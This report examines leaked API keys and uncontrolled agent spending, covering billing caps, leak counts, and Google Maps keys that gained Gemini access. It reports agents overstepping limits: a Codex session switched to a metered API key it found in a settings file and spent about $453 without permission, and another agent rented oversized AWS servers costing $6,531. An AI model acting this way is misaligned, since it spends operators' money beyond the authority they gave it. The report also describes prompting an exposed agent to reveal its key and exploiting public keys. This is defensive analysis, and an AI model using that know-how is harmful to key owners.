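# Leaked API keys and runaway spending as a threat model for autonomous agents

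## How keys, meters and spending limits work

An API key is a string of characters that identifies an account to an online service. Cloud and AI services mostly charge by use, so anyone who has the key can run up charges on the account. In February 2026, somebody used a key belonging to a three-developer startup in Mexico to run Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The startup normally spent about $180 a month, but within 48 hours it owed $82,314, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Techzine reported that when the startup asked for help, Google cited "shared responsibility", under which Google secures the cloud and customers look after their own keys.

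No AI agent was involved in that loss. But agents hold the same kind of keys and spend money with them without a person approving each step, so the same mechanics determine how much an agent can lose.

### Keys and meters

A program that uses an online service sends its key with every request. The service looks up the account, does the work and adds the price to that account's bill, whoever sent the request. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* classes API keys as bearer credentials, meaning that possession alone is enough to use them, and Yankulin warns Google's customers in *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* that "ANYONE can use it". API keys, passwords and access tokens are all secrets, or strings that grant access. An API key usually works on its own until somebody deletes it, whereas a password often needs a second proof of identity and many access tokens expire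 within hours.

The key also has to be stored where the program can read it, such as a settings file, the source code or the disk of a rented server, and an attacker could steal it from any of them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares an API key to a credit card number, since whoever obtains it can run up charges to the owner's account. Yankulin recommends deleting a stolen key first and investigating afterwards, as one would with a card. Unlike a credit card, which has its own credit limit, a Google key has no billing settings of its own, according to Google's *Billing*. It is subject to the limits of its project (the folder in which a customer groups services), and the usage of all the keys in a project counts toward one total.

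A metered service bills for the amount used, in units such as hours of a rented server, gigabytes of data transferred or, for language models, tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers set separate prices for the text that goes into the model (input) and the text that comes out (output). Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A request with 50,000 tokens of input and a 2,000-token answer costs 48 cents, 40 for the input and 8 for the output. One such request every second for two days costs about $83,000, roughly the startup's bill.

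Customers pay for metered use either in arrears or in advance. If they pay in arrears, the provider collects the charges at the end of the month, or sooner if the charges reach an amount assigned to the account. If they pay in advance, they buy credits, which their usage draws down. When a prepaid balance at Google reaches zero, every Gemini key on that billing account stops working at once.

Paying in advance mostly limits losses if the balance is small. Auto-reload can remove that limit by charging the customer's card for more credits whenever the balance runs low. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, auto-reload is on by default during setup, and the monthly limit on reloads is optional. The cut-off can also come late, so OpenAI tells customers not to rely on the balance as "an instantaneous spending cutoff". Usage during the delay creates a negative balance,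 which OpenAI deducts from the next purchase.

### Agents

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and holds the accounts it spends from.

An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, which might include running a command, fetching a web page or renting a server. The model replies with either a final answer or the name of a tool and its inputs. If the reply names a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This continues until the model gives a final answer or something outside the loop stops it.

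The operator pays for the tokens used in every model call and for the metered services used in some tool calls. The token cost grows faster than the number of steps because each turn re-sends everything that came before it. Oz writes in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that it grows with the square of the session's length. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, turn k takes in 5,000 × k tokens, and n turns take in 5,000 × n(n + 1)/2 altogether. Ten turns therefore use 275,000 input tokens, which cost $2.20 at the price of Fable 5.2, and a hundred turns use 25.25 million, which cost $202.

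Caching reduces this cost. The provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. At Fable 5.2's cached rate of $0.20 per million tokens, the repeated text in the hundred-turn session costs about $5 instead of $198. The cost still grows quadratically.

Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can keep up engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If all the subagents draw on one account, the account's spending rate rises with the number of subagents.

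An agent needs an API key to call a commercial model, and its tools often run on the same machine where that key is stored. Unless the operator has separated the tools from the key, a command the agent runs can read the key that authorizes the agent's spending.

### Rate limits, alerts, caps and scope

People use the word "limit" for several controls that affect a bill differently. A rate limit restricts use per unit of time, such as requests or tokens per minute. A spending alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount but does not stop further use. A hard cap makes the service refuse further use once spending reaches a set amount. A credential's scope is the set of services and actions it permits.

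Providers set rate limits largely to share out capacity and deter abuse, but these also indirectly limit how fast a customer can spend. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers on the lowest of the three standard tiers may send Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 input tokens a minute and receive up to 100,000 output tokens. At list prices, the input and output would each cost $4 a minute, for a total of $480 an hour. The actual maximum is somewhat higher because cached text costs money without counting toward the limit, and most other models have separate limits.

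A rate limit does not cap total spending. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum from around December 2025, a user described a thief who had sent more than a billion requests on a stolen key over about a month. Google's service refused 99% of them, but the remaining 1%, some ten million requests, cost $6,909. This is one user's account of a disputed bill, but the figures are consistent with each other. The refusals kept the average loss below $10 an hour, but the losses continued for about a month.

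Spending alerts and caps are easy to confuse, partly because they can share a settings screen. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a field where the customer enters a monthly amount. Requests fail when spending reaches that amount only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". An alert set to the same amount sends a message but lets requests continue.

Providers also impose their own caps. Anthropic's lowest standard tier is capped at $500 a month, which a thief spending at the $480-an-hour rate would hit in a little over an hour. The highest standard tier is capped at $200,000, and customers with individually arranged terms have no cap. So the default protection gets weaker as a customer grows, and a large customer who wants a tight cap has to set one. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes between the limit OpenAI assigns, the customer's own spend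 limit, the prepaid balance and the rate limits. Any one of them can block a request, even when the others would allow it.

A key's scope determines which services it can be used to buy. Yankulin distinguishes API restrictions, which list the services a key can reach, from application restrictions, which list the websites, internet addresses or mobile apps that may use it. A thief who copies a key that works only from the owner's server cannot simply use it from elsewhere. But restricting a key to Gemini does not limit how much can be spent on Gemini.

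A key's scope affects the bill most when the services it permits differ widely in price. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that usually paid Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, $10 to $15 a month. The agency had built a chatbot on Haiku, a cheap Claude model, and expected a bill under $100. Its keys gave full access to Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, where every model was available by default. Thieves obtained the keys and spent $14,000 in a day.

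### The size of a loss

All of these controls act on one simple relation:

loss = spending rate × time until access stops

A hard cap puts a ceiling on the product, though a slightly leaky one. Caps rely on billing figures, and billing lag, the time between the use of a service and its appearance in those figures, lets some extra spending through. Let r be the spending rate per hour, t the hours until access stops by other means, C the part of the cap still unused and d the billing lag in hours. Then, for a steady rate,

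loss = min(r × t, C + r × d)

The delay in billing data can matter more than the size of the cap. The startup lost an average of $1,715 an hour. At that rate, with a $250 cap and none of it already spent, it would have lost about $536 if the delay were ten minutes, which is about the longest Google gives for billing data in AI Studio. With a delay of 24 hours, which InfoQ reports as the upper end for AWS's billing data, it would have lost more than $41,000. Monthly caps also reset on the first of the month, so an unnoticed theft that continues into the next month can use up two of them.

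Two further cases help show the range of spending rates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that a thief used about $600,000 worth of its model credits over three weeks. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that rented AWS servers to scan a hobbyist network and cost its operator $6,531.

| Loss | Amount | Duration | Average per hour |
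|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's Gemini key | $82,314 | 48 hours | about $1,715 |
| METR's model key | about $600,000 | three weeks | about $1,190 |
| Agency's AWS keys | $14,000 | one day | about $583 |
| DN42 agent | $6,531 | 24 hours | about $272 |

METR's credits drained more slowly than the startup's money, but the total was seven times as large because the theft lasted ten times as long. At the same average rate, it would have cost about $57,000 if somebody had cut off the thief after 48 hours. How much each theft differed from ordinary use probably affected how quickly it was noticed. The theft from the startup ran at nearly 7,000 times the company's normal spending of about 25 cents an hour. METR routinely runs evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens, and the stolen usage did not stand out.

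These averages are only as accurate as the durations used to calculate them, and they hide peaks. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer reported that an abuser had spent about $6,000 through an idle project within roughly 40 minutes on 28 April 2026. That averages $250 an hour over the whole day, less than the DN42 agent's rate, but $9,000 an hour during the burst. Someone checking the bill once a day would have been far too late to stop it. Google's automated systems suspended the project soon after the spike.

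### Four routes to a loss

The relation between rate and time is the same however the spending begins. The cases fall into four groups according to how the spender got the authority to spend.

In the most familiar route, a thief takes a key from where its owner left it. The agency's attackers, for example, copied its keys from a rented server. Using stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense is called LLMjacking. This route requires an attacker but no agent. The owner can prevent the theft by storing the key out of reach, or reduce the loss by narrowing the key's scope. The provider can also step in. The startup's developer argued that Google should have frozen the service pending review when spending jumped so much, and should offer a spending cap for each API.

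An attacker can also get an agent to hand over its key. METR's thief found an agent that a faulty login check had left open to the internet, and prompted it to reveal its key. An attacker who can't reach the agent directly can use prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The operator is best placed to prevent this kind of theft, by blocking strangers' access to the agent and storing the key where the agent's tools can't reach it. Training the model to refuse such requests should help, but an operator who relies on this needs the model to refuse every time. A provider can limit the damage by letting customers set a spending limit on a key, but METR had no way to set one on the key it lost.

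An agent with valid authority can spend without limit even when no attacker is involved. The DN42 agent's operator gave it an AWS key and a deadline, and it rented five large servers and other equipment for a job that members of the network estimated a $5-a-month machine could handle. An agent stuck in a loop can do similar damage through model calls alone. Outsiders sometimes provoke such spending on purpose, in an attack called denial of wallet, which harms the victim by driving up a metered bill. The operator could have prevented the DN42 loss with a rule that blocked large servers, and AWS could have limited it by updating billing data quickly enough to trigger a budget control in time.

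The remaining route, in which an agent obtains authority that nobody gave it, is the hardest to distinguish from the others. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, posted on OpenAI's forum by a developer with the username dev112, describes a case from July 2026 that involved no attacker. A session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used up its subscription allowance partway through a large job. It then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's metered service with a key from a settings file in its working folder, and spent about $453 in a day. This differs from ordinary overspending because the developer had put the key there for another program and had given the agent a job to do on a subscription. The developer had left the key within reach and never forbidden its use, but access to the folder was not permission to spend with the key. The developer could have prevented the loss by moving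 the key, and OpenAI could have prevented it by building Codex to ask before switching from the subscription to metered billing.

The provider can barely tell these cases apart, because in each one it receives well-formed requests under a valid key. OpenAI's support staff told dev112 that traffic from such scripts counts as ordinary API usage. Google's support staff told the user with the billion requests that usage not caused by a Google error generally counts as "valid usage", even if the customer didn't intend it. Keeping a key secret therefore protects against theft but not against an agent that overspends with its own key. A hard cap that the provider enforces promptly limits the loss whoever holds the key.

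## How many keys leak, where, and how long they keep working

Thieves can often get a key without breaking into anything, because developers publish working keys by mistake. Many of these leaks happen on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Developers there keep each project in a repository, save their work as commits (sets of changes) and push the commits to GitHub's servers. Anyone can read everything in a public repository, including its earlier versions, so a key usually stays readable even after a later commit removes it.

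Nobody has a complete count of leaked keys. The existing figures come from secret scanners, which are programs that search text for strings that look like credentials. These figures depend heavily on what each scanner counts as a secret.

### How scanners recognise a key

Many providers give their keys a distinctive format. For example, live keys for the payment company Stripe start with "sk_live". Scanners can search for these formats with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a set of strings.

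How well pattern matching finds working keys depends on the key's format. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) ran the open-source scanner TruffleHog on about 10 million websites. Access tokens for the messaging service Telegram consist of a number, a colon and a string of characters, and 186 of the 219 strings that matched this format worked. The pattern for GitHub's access tokens was much looser. It matched strings of 40 hexadecimal characters (digits and the letters a to f), which websites also use for many other purposes, and 119 of the 1.9 million matches worked.

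Passwords and home-made keys have no standard format, so scanners look for randomness instead. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, and the sum runs over the different characters in the string. A string of one repeated character has an entropy of 0 bits, and a string that uses all 16 hexadecimal characters equally often has 4. The scanner flags strings whose entropy exceeds a threshold, but session identifiers and file fingerprints look just as random as keys. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper about decoy credentials, describes TruffleHog as combining patterns with entropy thresholds, while the security company GitGuardian uses machine learning to classify candidates.

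The most reliable way to check whether a leaked key still works is to try it. For AWS, TruffleHog sends a request called GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account that the key belongs to and changes nothing. If AWS accepts the request, the key works. Each provider needs its own test, though, and an accepted request doesn't show what someone could buy with the key.

Demir and colleagues found roughly 2 million candidates, but only 1,748 (0.09%) passed this test. Many of the failures had never been keys. But for OpenAI, Stripe and AWS, whose key formats are distinctive, most failures were well-formed keys already revoked or replaced.

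Counts of leaked keys may overstate how many work if the keys weren't tested. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports 829,580 leaked secrets in 682 open-source Android projects, which were 19.2% of the projects scanned. That is an average of more than 1,200 secrets per affected project, and about 97% of the secrets matched a generic pattern for API keys. Most were probably not separate working keys.

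### GitGuardian's count

The most widely quoted totals come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company scans public GitHub commits as they appear. It counts secrets with distinctive formats directly and applies extra filters to types that produce more false alarms. It found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%.

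GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it benefits when the problem looks large and growing. Its data are less alarming when adjusted for GitHub's growth. Public commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The number of active developers rose by 33%, so secrets per developer barely changed. However, AI service secrets per commit rose by about 27%.

Some of that last increase may come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and notes that secrets it might once have classified as generic now count toward a specific provider.

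The comparison between years also depends on revisions to the data. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes GitGuardian's earlier figure of 23.8 million for 2024, but a 34% rise to 28.65 million implies a 2024 total of about 21.4 million. The figures differ because GitGuardian reprocessed its data back to 2021 with a better filter for false alarms, which made the series more consistent but removed about a tenth of the old 2024 count. The paper calls the earlier figure "a vendor measurement, not a census", which is equally true of the new one.

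The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models, including those that run agents, to outside tools and data. Its configuration files often contain the keys for those tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. It partly blames setup guides for popular tools, which tell users to paste a key straight into the file.

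### Commits made with Claude Code

GitGuardian found that commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% over 2025, against 1.5% for all public commits. There were 28.65 million secrets in 1.94 billion commits, or 1.5 per hundred, so the rate is probably the number of secrets per hundred commits rather than the share of commits with a leak, as the company describes it. If so, a commit with ten keys counts ten times.

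GitGuardian identified the Claude Code commits by a "Co-Authored-By" line naming Claude, which Claude Code can add to commit messages. Users can delete the line, and it isn't added when someone pastes in Claude's code and commits it by hand. The Claude Code group therefore includes only commits that kept the line, and an unknown amount of unlabelled AI-written code is in the comparison group.

The two groups also differed in ways that affect leaks. From April onward, the Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines on average, which would explain nearly the whole gap if the chance of including a key grows in proportion to the amount of code. The projects probably differed too. Someone trying a new coding agent is more likely to be starting a project and connecting it to outside services, which is when keys enter the code, than fixing a typo in an old one. Less experienced programmers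 may also rely more on such tools and know less about storing keys. GitGuardian compared the raw rates without adjusting for any of these differences.

The rate also changed a lot during the year. It peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for human commits. GitGuardian points out that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September. But monthly Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the mix of people and projects must have changed as well. (The monthly and annual figures don't quite fit together. A rate of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, and an annual average can't exceed the highest month, so GitGuardian must have counted the two differently.)

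A good test of whether the tool caused leaks would compare commits of similar size by the same developers, on similar projects, with and without it. GitGuardian warns that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", since a person decides what to push. By the end of 2025, the gap had nearly closed.

### Keys on live websites

Academic researchers have counted leaked secrets on GitHub for years. One early scan combined pattern matching with entropy checks and found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, according to *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025). Demir and colleagues instead examined what websites send to visitors' browsers, which scans of source code can't show.

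The researchers found 1,748 working keys for 14 services on 9,804 websites, or about one in a thousand. OpenAI accounted for 181 of the keys. The count is a lower bound, because they tested only those 14 services and looked only at landing pages. The services did not include Google's Gemini, although other researchers found public web pages containing 2,863 Google keys that could access it.

Most of the exposed keys (84%) were in JavaScript, the code that a website sends to run in the browser. Of those, 62% were in bundles, which are files that build tools make by combining many scripts. A developer may keep a key in a settings file that never goes to GitHub, but the build tool can still copy it into the bundle that every visitor downloads. A scanner that checks the repository would miss that key. The developer who lost about $6,000 in some 40 minutes had leaked a Gemini key in a bundle.

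### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian retests old leaked secrets each January. Of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. So fewer than one in ten of the secrets that worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later.

Other scans also found many keys that still worked long after they became public. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, searched a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories taken up to August 2025 and tested the possible credentials it found in July 2026. It reported in *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) that the median working credential had been public for 784 days and that the oldest dated from 2009. Demir and colleagues found that working keys on the websites they studied had been visible for 12 months on average.

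These ages describe only keys that nobody had revoked, so they don't represent the typical leak. A key that its owner revokes within a day has almost no chance of appearing in such a snapshot. Truffle Security's title is also less damning than it sounds, because its count leaves out revoked keys. On the other hand, the snapshot contained only the current version of each project's main branch, so the scan missed keys that remained only in the history.

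Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* avoids some of this problem by following the same keys over time. In autumn 2025, the company found about 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two smaller rivals of GitHub. It reported them to users and providers, yet 80.9% still worked six months later. Nearly two thirds of the developers had done nothing. In a third of the repositories with live secrets, someone had replaced the key in the current file, which leaves the old key readable in the history and doesn't deactivate it.

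Website owners also removed exposed keys without revoking them, so anyone who had already copied a key could still use it. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations, the number of exposed keys had halved, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865.

Replacing a key can be a lot of work, which partly explains the delay. GitGuardian notes that the same credential often sits in build systems, software images and several repositories, and revoking it breaks whatever still depends on it. A leaked key left active causes no disruption until someone misuses it.

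### How soon somebody tries a leaked key

Researchers have studied what happens to leaked keys by leaking some on purpose and recording every use. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* lists such experiments going back to 2020. The security company Cybenari left keys in many kinds of public places, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* gives the fastest times. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus, which is building a monitoring service, put AWS keys in 75 private repositories and then made the repositories public. Truffle Security placed decoy keys on three code-hosting sites.

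| Where the key was | First recorded use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| npm, a registry of JavaScript packages | under 60 seconds | ThreatDown |
| PyPI, a registry of Python packages | 119 seconds | ThreatDown |
| GitHub | 127 seconds | ThreatDown |
| GitHub repository made public | 6 minutes | Codatus |
| Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes | ThreatDown |
| Web server | 47 hours | ThreatDown |
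| Bitbucket | none within 48 hours | Truffle Security |
| Docker Hub, a library of software images | 6.9 days | ThreatDown |

How quickly a leaked key is found probably depends on how easily a program can watch the place where it leaked. GitHub publishes a live feed of new commits, and Truffle Security's decoy there received 43 hits in the first hour, compared with two on GitLab. Entro Labs reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that it leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, and that the first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest.

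Outsiders used Codatus's keys 139 times, but 134 of those uses only checked whether the key worked, so the first use of a leaked key may not be abuse. One operation made 126 of the checks, repeating them for a day. The other five uses came from a single visitor, who listed the account's servers and databases. Nobody ran up a bill. The checks could come from thieves building a stock of keys to use or sell later, but some could come from researchers, whose scanners send the same request.

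Heavy spending can start weeks after a key leaks. Permiso, another security company, leaked a key to an account on Amazon's Bedrock and saw the first activity within minutes. But according to SC Media, large-scale use of the models began only about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts. An owner who sees no charges in the first week therefore can't conclude that nobody has the key. Making the repository private again doesn't necessarily stop people using the key, as 38 of the 139 uses in Codatus's test came after the company had done so.

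### Blocking keys before they leak

Since February 2024, GitHub has applied push protection by default to everyone who pushes to a public repository (GitHub, *Keeping secrets out of public repositories*, 2024). It scans each push before accepting it. If it finds a supported type of secret, it refuses the push until the developer removes the secret or overrides the block.

Truffle Security, which sells a competing scanner, estimates that turning push protection on by default roughly halved the rate at which recognised types of credentials reach public code. Even so, just under 200,000 of the 543,699 working credentials reached public code after the change, and 51.8% of the total were in formats that push protection doesn't recognise.

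New vendors are a particular weakness because GitHub needs a pattern for each type of key that is precise enough not to keep blocking harmless code. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025) announced detectors for DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral keys only in autumn 2025, and at first these detected leaks without blocking them. GitGuardian counted 113,000 leaked DeepSeek keys that year. GitHub began blocking Mistral keys by default in August 2026, about ten months after announcing the detector, according to its *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026). Keys for OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account, were the fastest-growing type of leak GitGuardian found in 2025. GitHub began blocking them by default around June 2026, according to its *Secret scanning updates* (2026).

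Developers can also override the block, and doing so triggers no alert if their only protection is the personal default (GitHub, *What is push protection?*). They can turn off the whole feature, too. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had done this and published passwords and administrator keys for three AWS accounts. The repository was created in November 2025 and stayed online until May 2026.

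### Revoking keys after they leak

When GitHub finds a key in a public repository, it can also tell the company that issued the key, but only if the company has joined GitHub's partner programme and GitHub has a pattern for its keys. Lovable Labs, which makes an AI tool for building apps, joined in August 2026. If the company is outside the programme, the key's owner has to notice the leak and act.

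Partners respond differently. Anthropic deactivates the key automatically and emails the user, according to its *API key best practices*. AWS applies a quarantine policy that blocks certain actions but, in its words, aims at "not impacting the existing resources". This spares customers whose running systems depend on the key, but it also means that a quarantined key can still pass a validity test.

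In Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 88% of 10,616 leaked AWS keys still worked in August 2026. AWS may have quarantined some of these, so the share that a thief could use to rent servers or run models may be lower. But The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* points out that quarantine is no substitute for revocation, since it still permits a number of harmful actions. In Codatus's test, AWS also took between 4.5 and 9 hours to apply the quarantine, while the first outsider arrived after six minutes. At the Mexican startup's average rate of loss, 4.5 hours would cost about $7,700.

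Still, involving the provider seems to help get leaked keys revoked. Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket, where providers get less help finding them.

GitHub's free scanning and its reports to providers cover only public code. An organisation needs a paid product to scan its private repositories, according to GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns*, and push protection for them is off until an administrator enables it. GitHub is reasonable not to report keys in private repositories to providers, since a key shared among colleagues hasn't leaked to the public and revoking it could take down a working system. But people are less careful with keys in private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of public ones. The internal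 sample may not be typical, but the difference is large. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside organisations in 2025, 28% came entirely from tools other than code repositories, such as Slack and Jira.

The computers where developers and agents work hold many more keys. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the data stolen from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of them still worked. On average, each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting the copy in the project folder would usually have left several others for a thief or an agent to find.

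## Old Google Maps keys that gained access to Gemini

Some API keys are public on purpose. When a website shows a Google map, the visitor's browser requests the map directly from Google, so the page has to contain a key, and anyone can read it in the page's source code. Google instructed Maps developers to paste the key into the page, and wrote in the security checklist for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, that API keys are not secrets. Google used the keys mainly to identify which project to bill.

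In late 2025, Truffle Security found that some of these keys also worked with Gemini. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon describes how the keys gained this access without anyone editing them.

### How a map key became a Gemini key

A Google key can use a service only if the customer has enabled that service in the key's project and the key's own API restrictions permit it. In symbols,

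A(t) = E(t) ∩ R

where E(t) is the set of services enabled in the project at time t, R is the set that the key's restrictions permit, and A(t) is the set that the key can actually use. (This covers only services that accept API keys. Some of Google's require stronger credentials.) If a key has no restrictions, R contains everything and A(t) is simply E(t). Google's console created keys without restrictions by default.

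In the forum thread *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), Lúcio, who manages the website of a family tyre shop in Brazil, reconstructed the shop's case from Google's logs, showing the sequence of events.

1. On 12 June 2021, Lúcio created an unrestricted key for the map on the shop's public website. Google had no generative AI service that the key could have reached.
2. On 27 December 2025, Lúcio used AI Studio, Google's site for building with Gemini, to make a small internal tool for classifying tyres. AI Studio asked to enable Gemini in the same project, and Lúcio agreed.
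3. Nobody changed the map key, which stayed on the public website.
4. Gemini now accepted the map key, and charged its use to the shop.

AI Studio also created new keys for the tyre tool and restricted them to Gemini. So Google had considered what new keys should have access to, but enabling Gemini also gave the old Maps key access to it. According to Leon, Google did not warn customers about this on screen or by email.

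Exploiting such a key takes very little skill. An attacker copies the key from the web page's source (Google's keys start with "AIza") and sends Gemini a request with it. If the request succeeds, the attacker can run models at the owner's expense or use up the owner's quota, which stops the owner's Gemini tools from working. The attacker may also be able to read files the owner has uploaded to Gemini.

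Restricting the key to the shop's own website would not have helped much. Browsers report which page a request comes from in a header called the referrer, but a script can put any address there, as Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) points out. Only an API restriction would have stopped the map key from working with Gemini.

Google advised developers to restrict their keys before putting a site into production, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*. A developer who had limited a key to Maps was safe. In 2021, a developer who ignored that advice mostly risked being billed for someone else's map traffic. But Google had made unrestricted keys the default, and years later it increased the risk by giving those keys access to Gemini, so most of the blame seems to lie with the design.

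Leon attributes the problem to Google's use of one key format for two incompatible jobs, identifying a project in public and authorizing access to something private. Other companies issue a separate type of key for each job. Stripe, for example, has publishable keys for web pages and secret keys for servers, so a developer can tell from the key itself whether it belongs in a web page.

### The 2,863 keys

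Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of about 700 terabytes of public web pages, and found 2,863 working Google keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself.

The number probably undercounts exposed keys, since Common Crawl covers only part of the web and doesn't cover mobile apps. It may overcount old map keys, though, because it could include new Gemini keys that some developers paste into web pages by mistake. Leon doesn't explain how Truffle Security distinguished these from old keys. Leon describes the keys as originally deployed for services like Maps, but the company's follow-up, *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), says this only of "many" of them. Some of the working keys may also have been unable to run up large bills,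 because their projects had low quotas or no way to pay.

One of Google's own keys is better evidence for the mechanism than the total. It was in the source of a public website for a Google product, and Internet Archive copies show it there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, so it can't have been a leaked Gemini key. Nothing on the page used AI. When the researchers used the key to request a list of available models from Gemini, Gemini returned the list.

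Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google at first replied that the behaviour was intended. That answer makes some sense in a system where controls apply to whole projects and enabling a service is meant to make it available throughout the project, but less sense when Google has told customers to publish some of the project's keys.

After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini and promised to fix the underlying cause. It was still working on that fix when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February 2026. Truffle Security published its findings later that month, which warned customers but also showed thieves where to find keys.

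### What victims reported losing

Most accounts of losses come from people who were asking Google for refunds, so they had a reason to stress Google's part and play down their own. Few of the accounts include logs. The accounts also mix cases involving old Maps keys with cases where thieves stole keys in more ordinary ways.

| Victim | Reported loss | What is known about the key |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian tyre shop | about $14,000 | Maps key from 2021, public on the shop's website |
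| Owner of an unlaunched project | about $19,500 | Maps key from 2018; nobody has explained how thieves got it |
| Mexican startup | $82,314 | Origin of the leak not established |
| Indian education startup | about $80,000 | Key from AI Studio, so not an old map key |
| Owner of an internal business app | £14,500 | App built in AI Studio and uploaded to GitHub |

The tyre shop's case has the best evidence. Its usual bill was about $44 a month, so the loss equalled about 26 years of bills. Google's monitoring data attributed 593,546 of roughly 594,000 Gemini requests to the 2021 key. Somebody tried the key with one request on 8 June 2026 and another on 9 June, then ran a test of 104 requests on 10 June. The main traffic began three hours later, with 515,226 requests in the first hour, an average of 143 a second, and 78,886 in the next hour. Most requests generated text, but 43 generated video.

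Google charged the shop's card while the attack was still going on, and after each charge it raised the unpaid balance that would trigger the next one. Within 31 minutes it charged 2,000 reais (about $400), then 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, for a total of roughly $7,500. The next charge failed because the card had reached its limit, but the shop still owed the other $6,500 or so, which was pending when Lúcio posted.

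An automated warning of suspicious activity arrived about two hours after the attack. Lúcio turned Gemini off at 20:23 UTC, more than three hours after the attack had ended and too late to reduce the loss. The charges took ten hours to appear in the billing data according to Lúcio's first post, and roughly 32 hours according to a later one.

Yankulin describes a Google metric that could have given the shop a faster warning. It counts requests by key and by service. A map key should never send Gemini any requests, so an alert on the first one could have given the shop two days' notice. But to set up the alert, Lúcio would have had to know that the map key could reach Gemini, and an owner who knew that would have restricted the key.

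The 2018 case is weaker evidence. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, an organisation reported about $19,000 in charges on a key it had created for Maps on 30 November 2018. In an update on 10 September, it said the incident had happened nearly three months earlier, so around mid-June 2026. The Maps explanation is plausible because the key is older than Gemini. But the project never went into production, so it's unclear where thieves found the key, and the organisation doesn't say who enabled Gemini or when. Google approved an adjustment of $19,522.33.

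The Mexican startup's loss of February 2026, the largest well-publicised one, may not have involved an old Maps key. Truffle Security lists it among the consequences of the flaw and says attackers scraped keys from public web pages. Nobody has shown that this key had been on a web page or that the startup had made it for Maps. The thief could have taken an ordinary Gemini key from a repository or a developer's computer. Truffle Security also repeats one developer's claim of a $1 million bill, again without evidence of how the key leaked.

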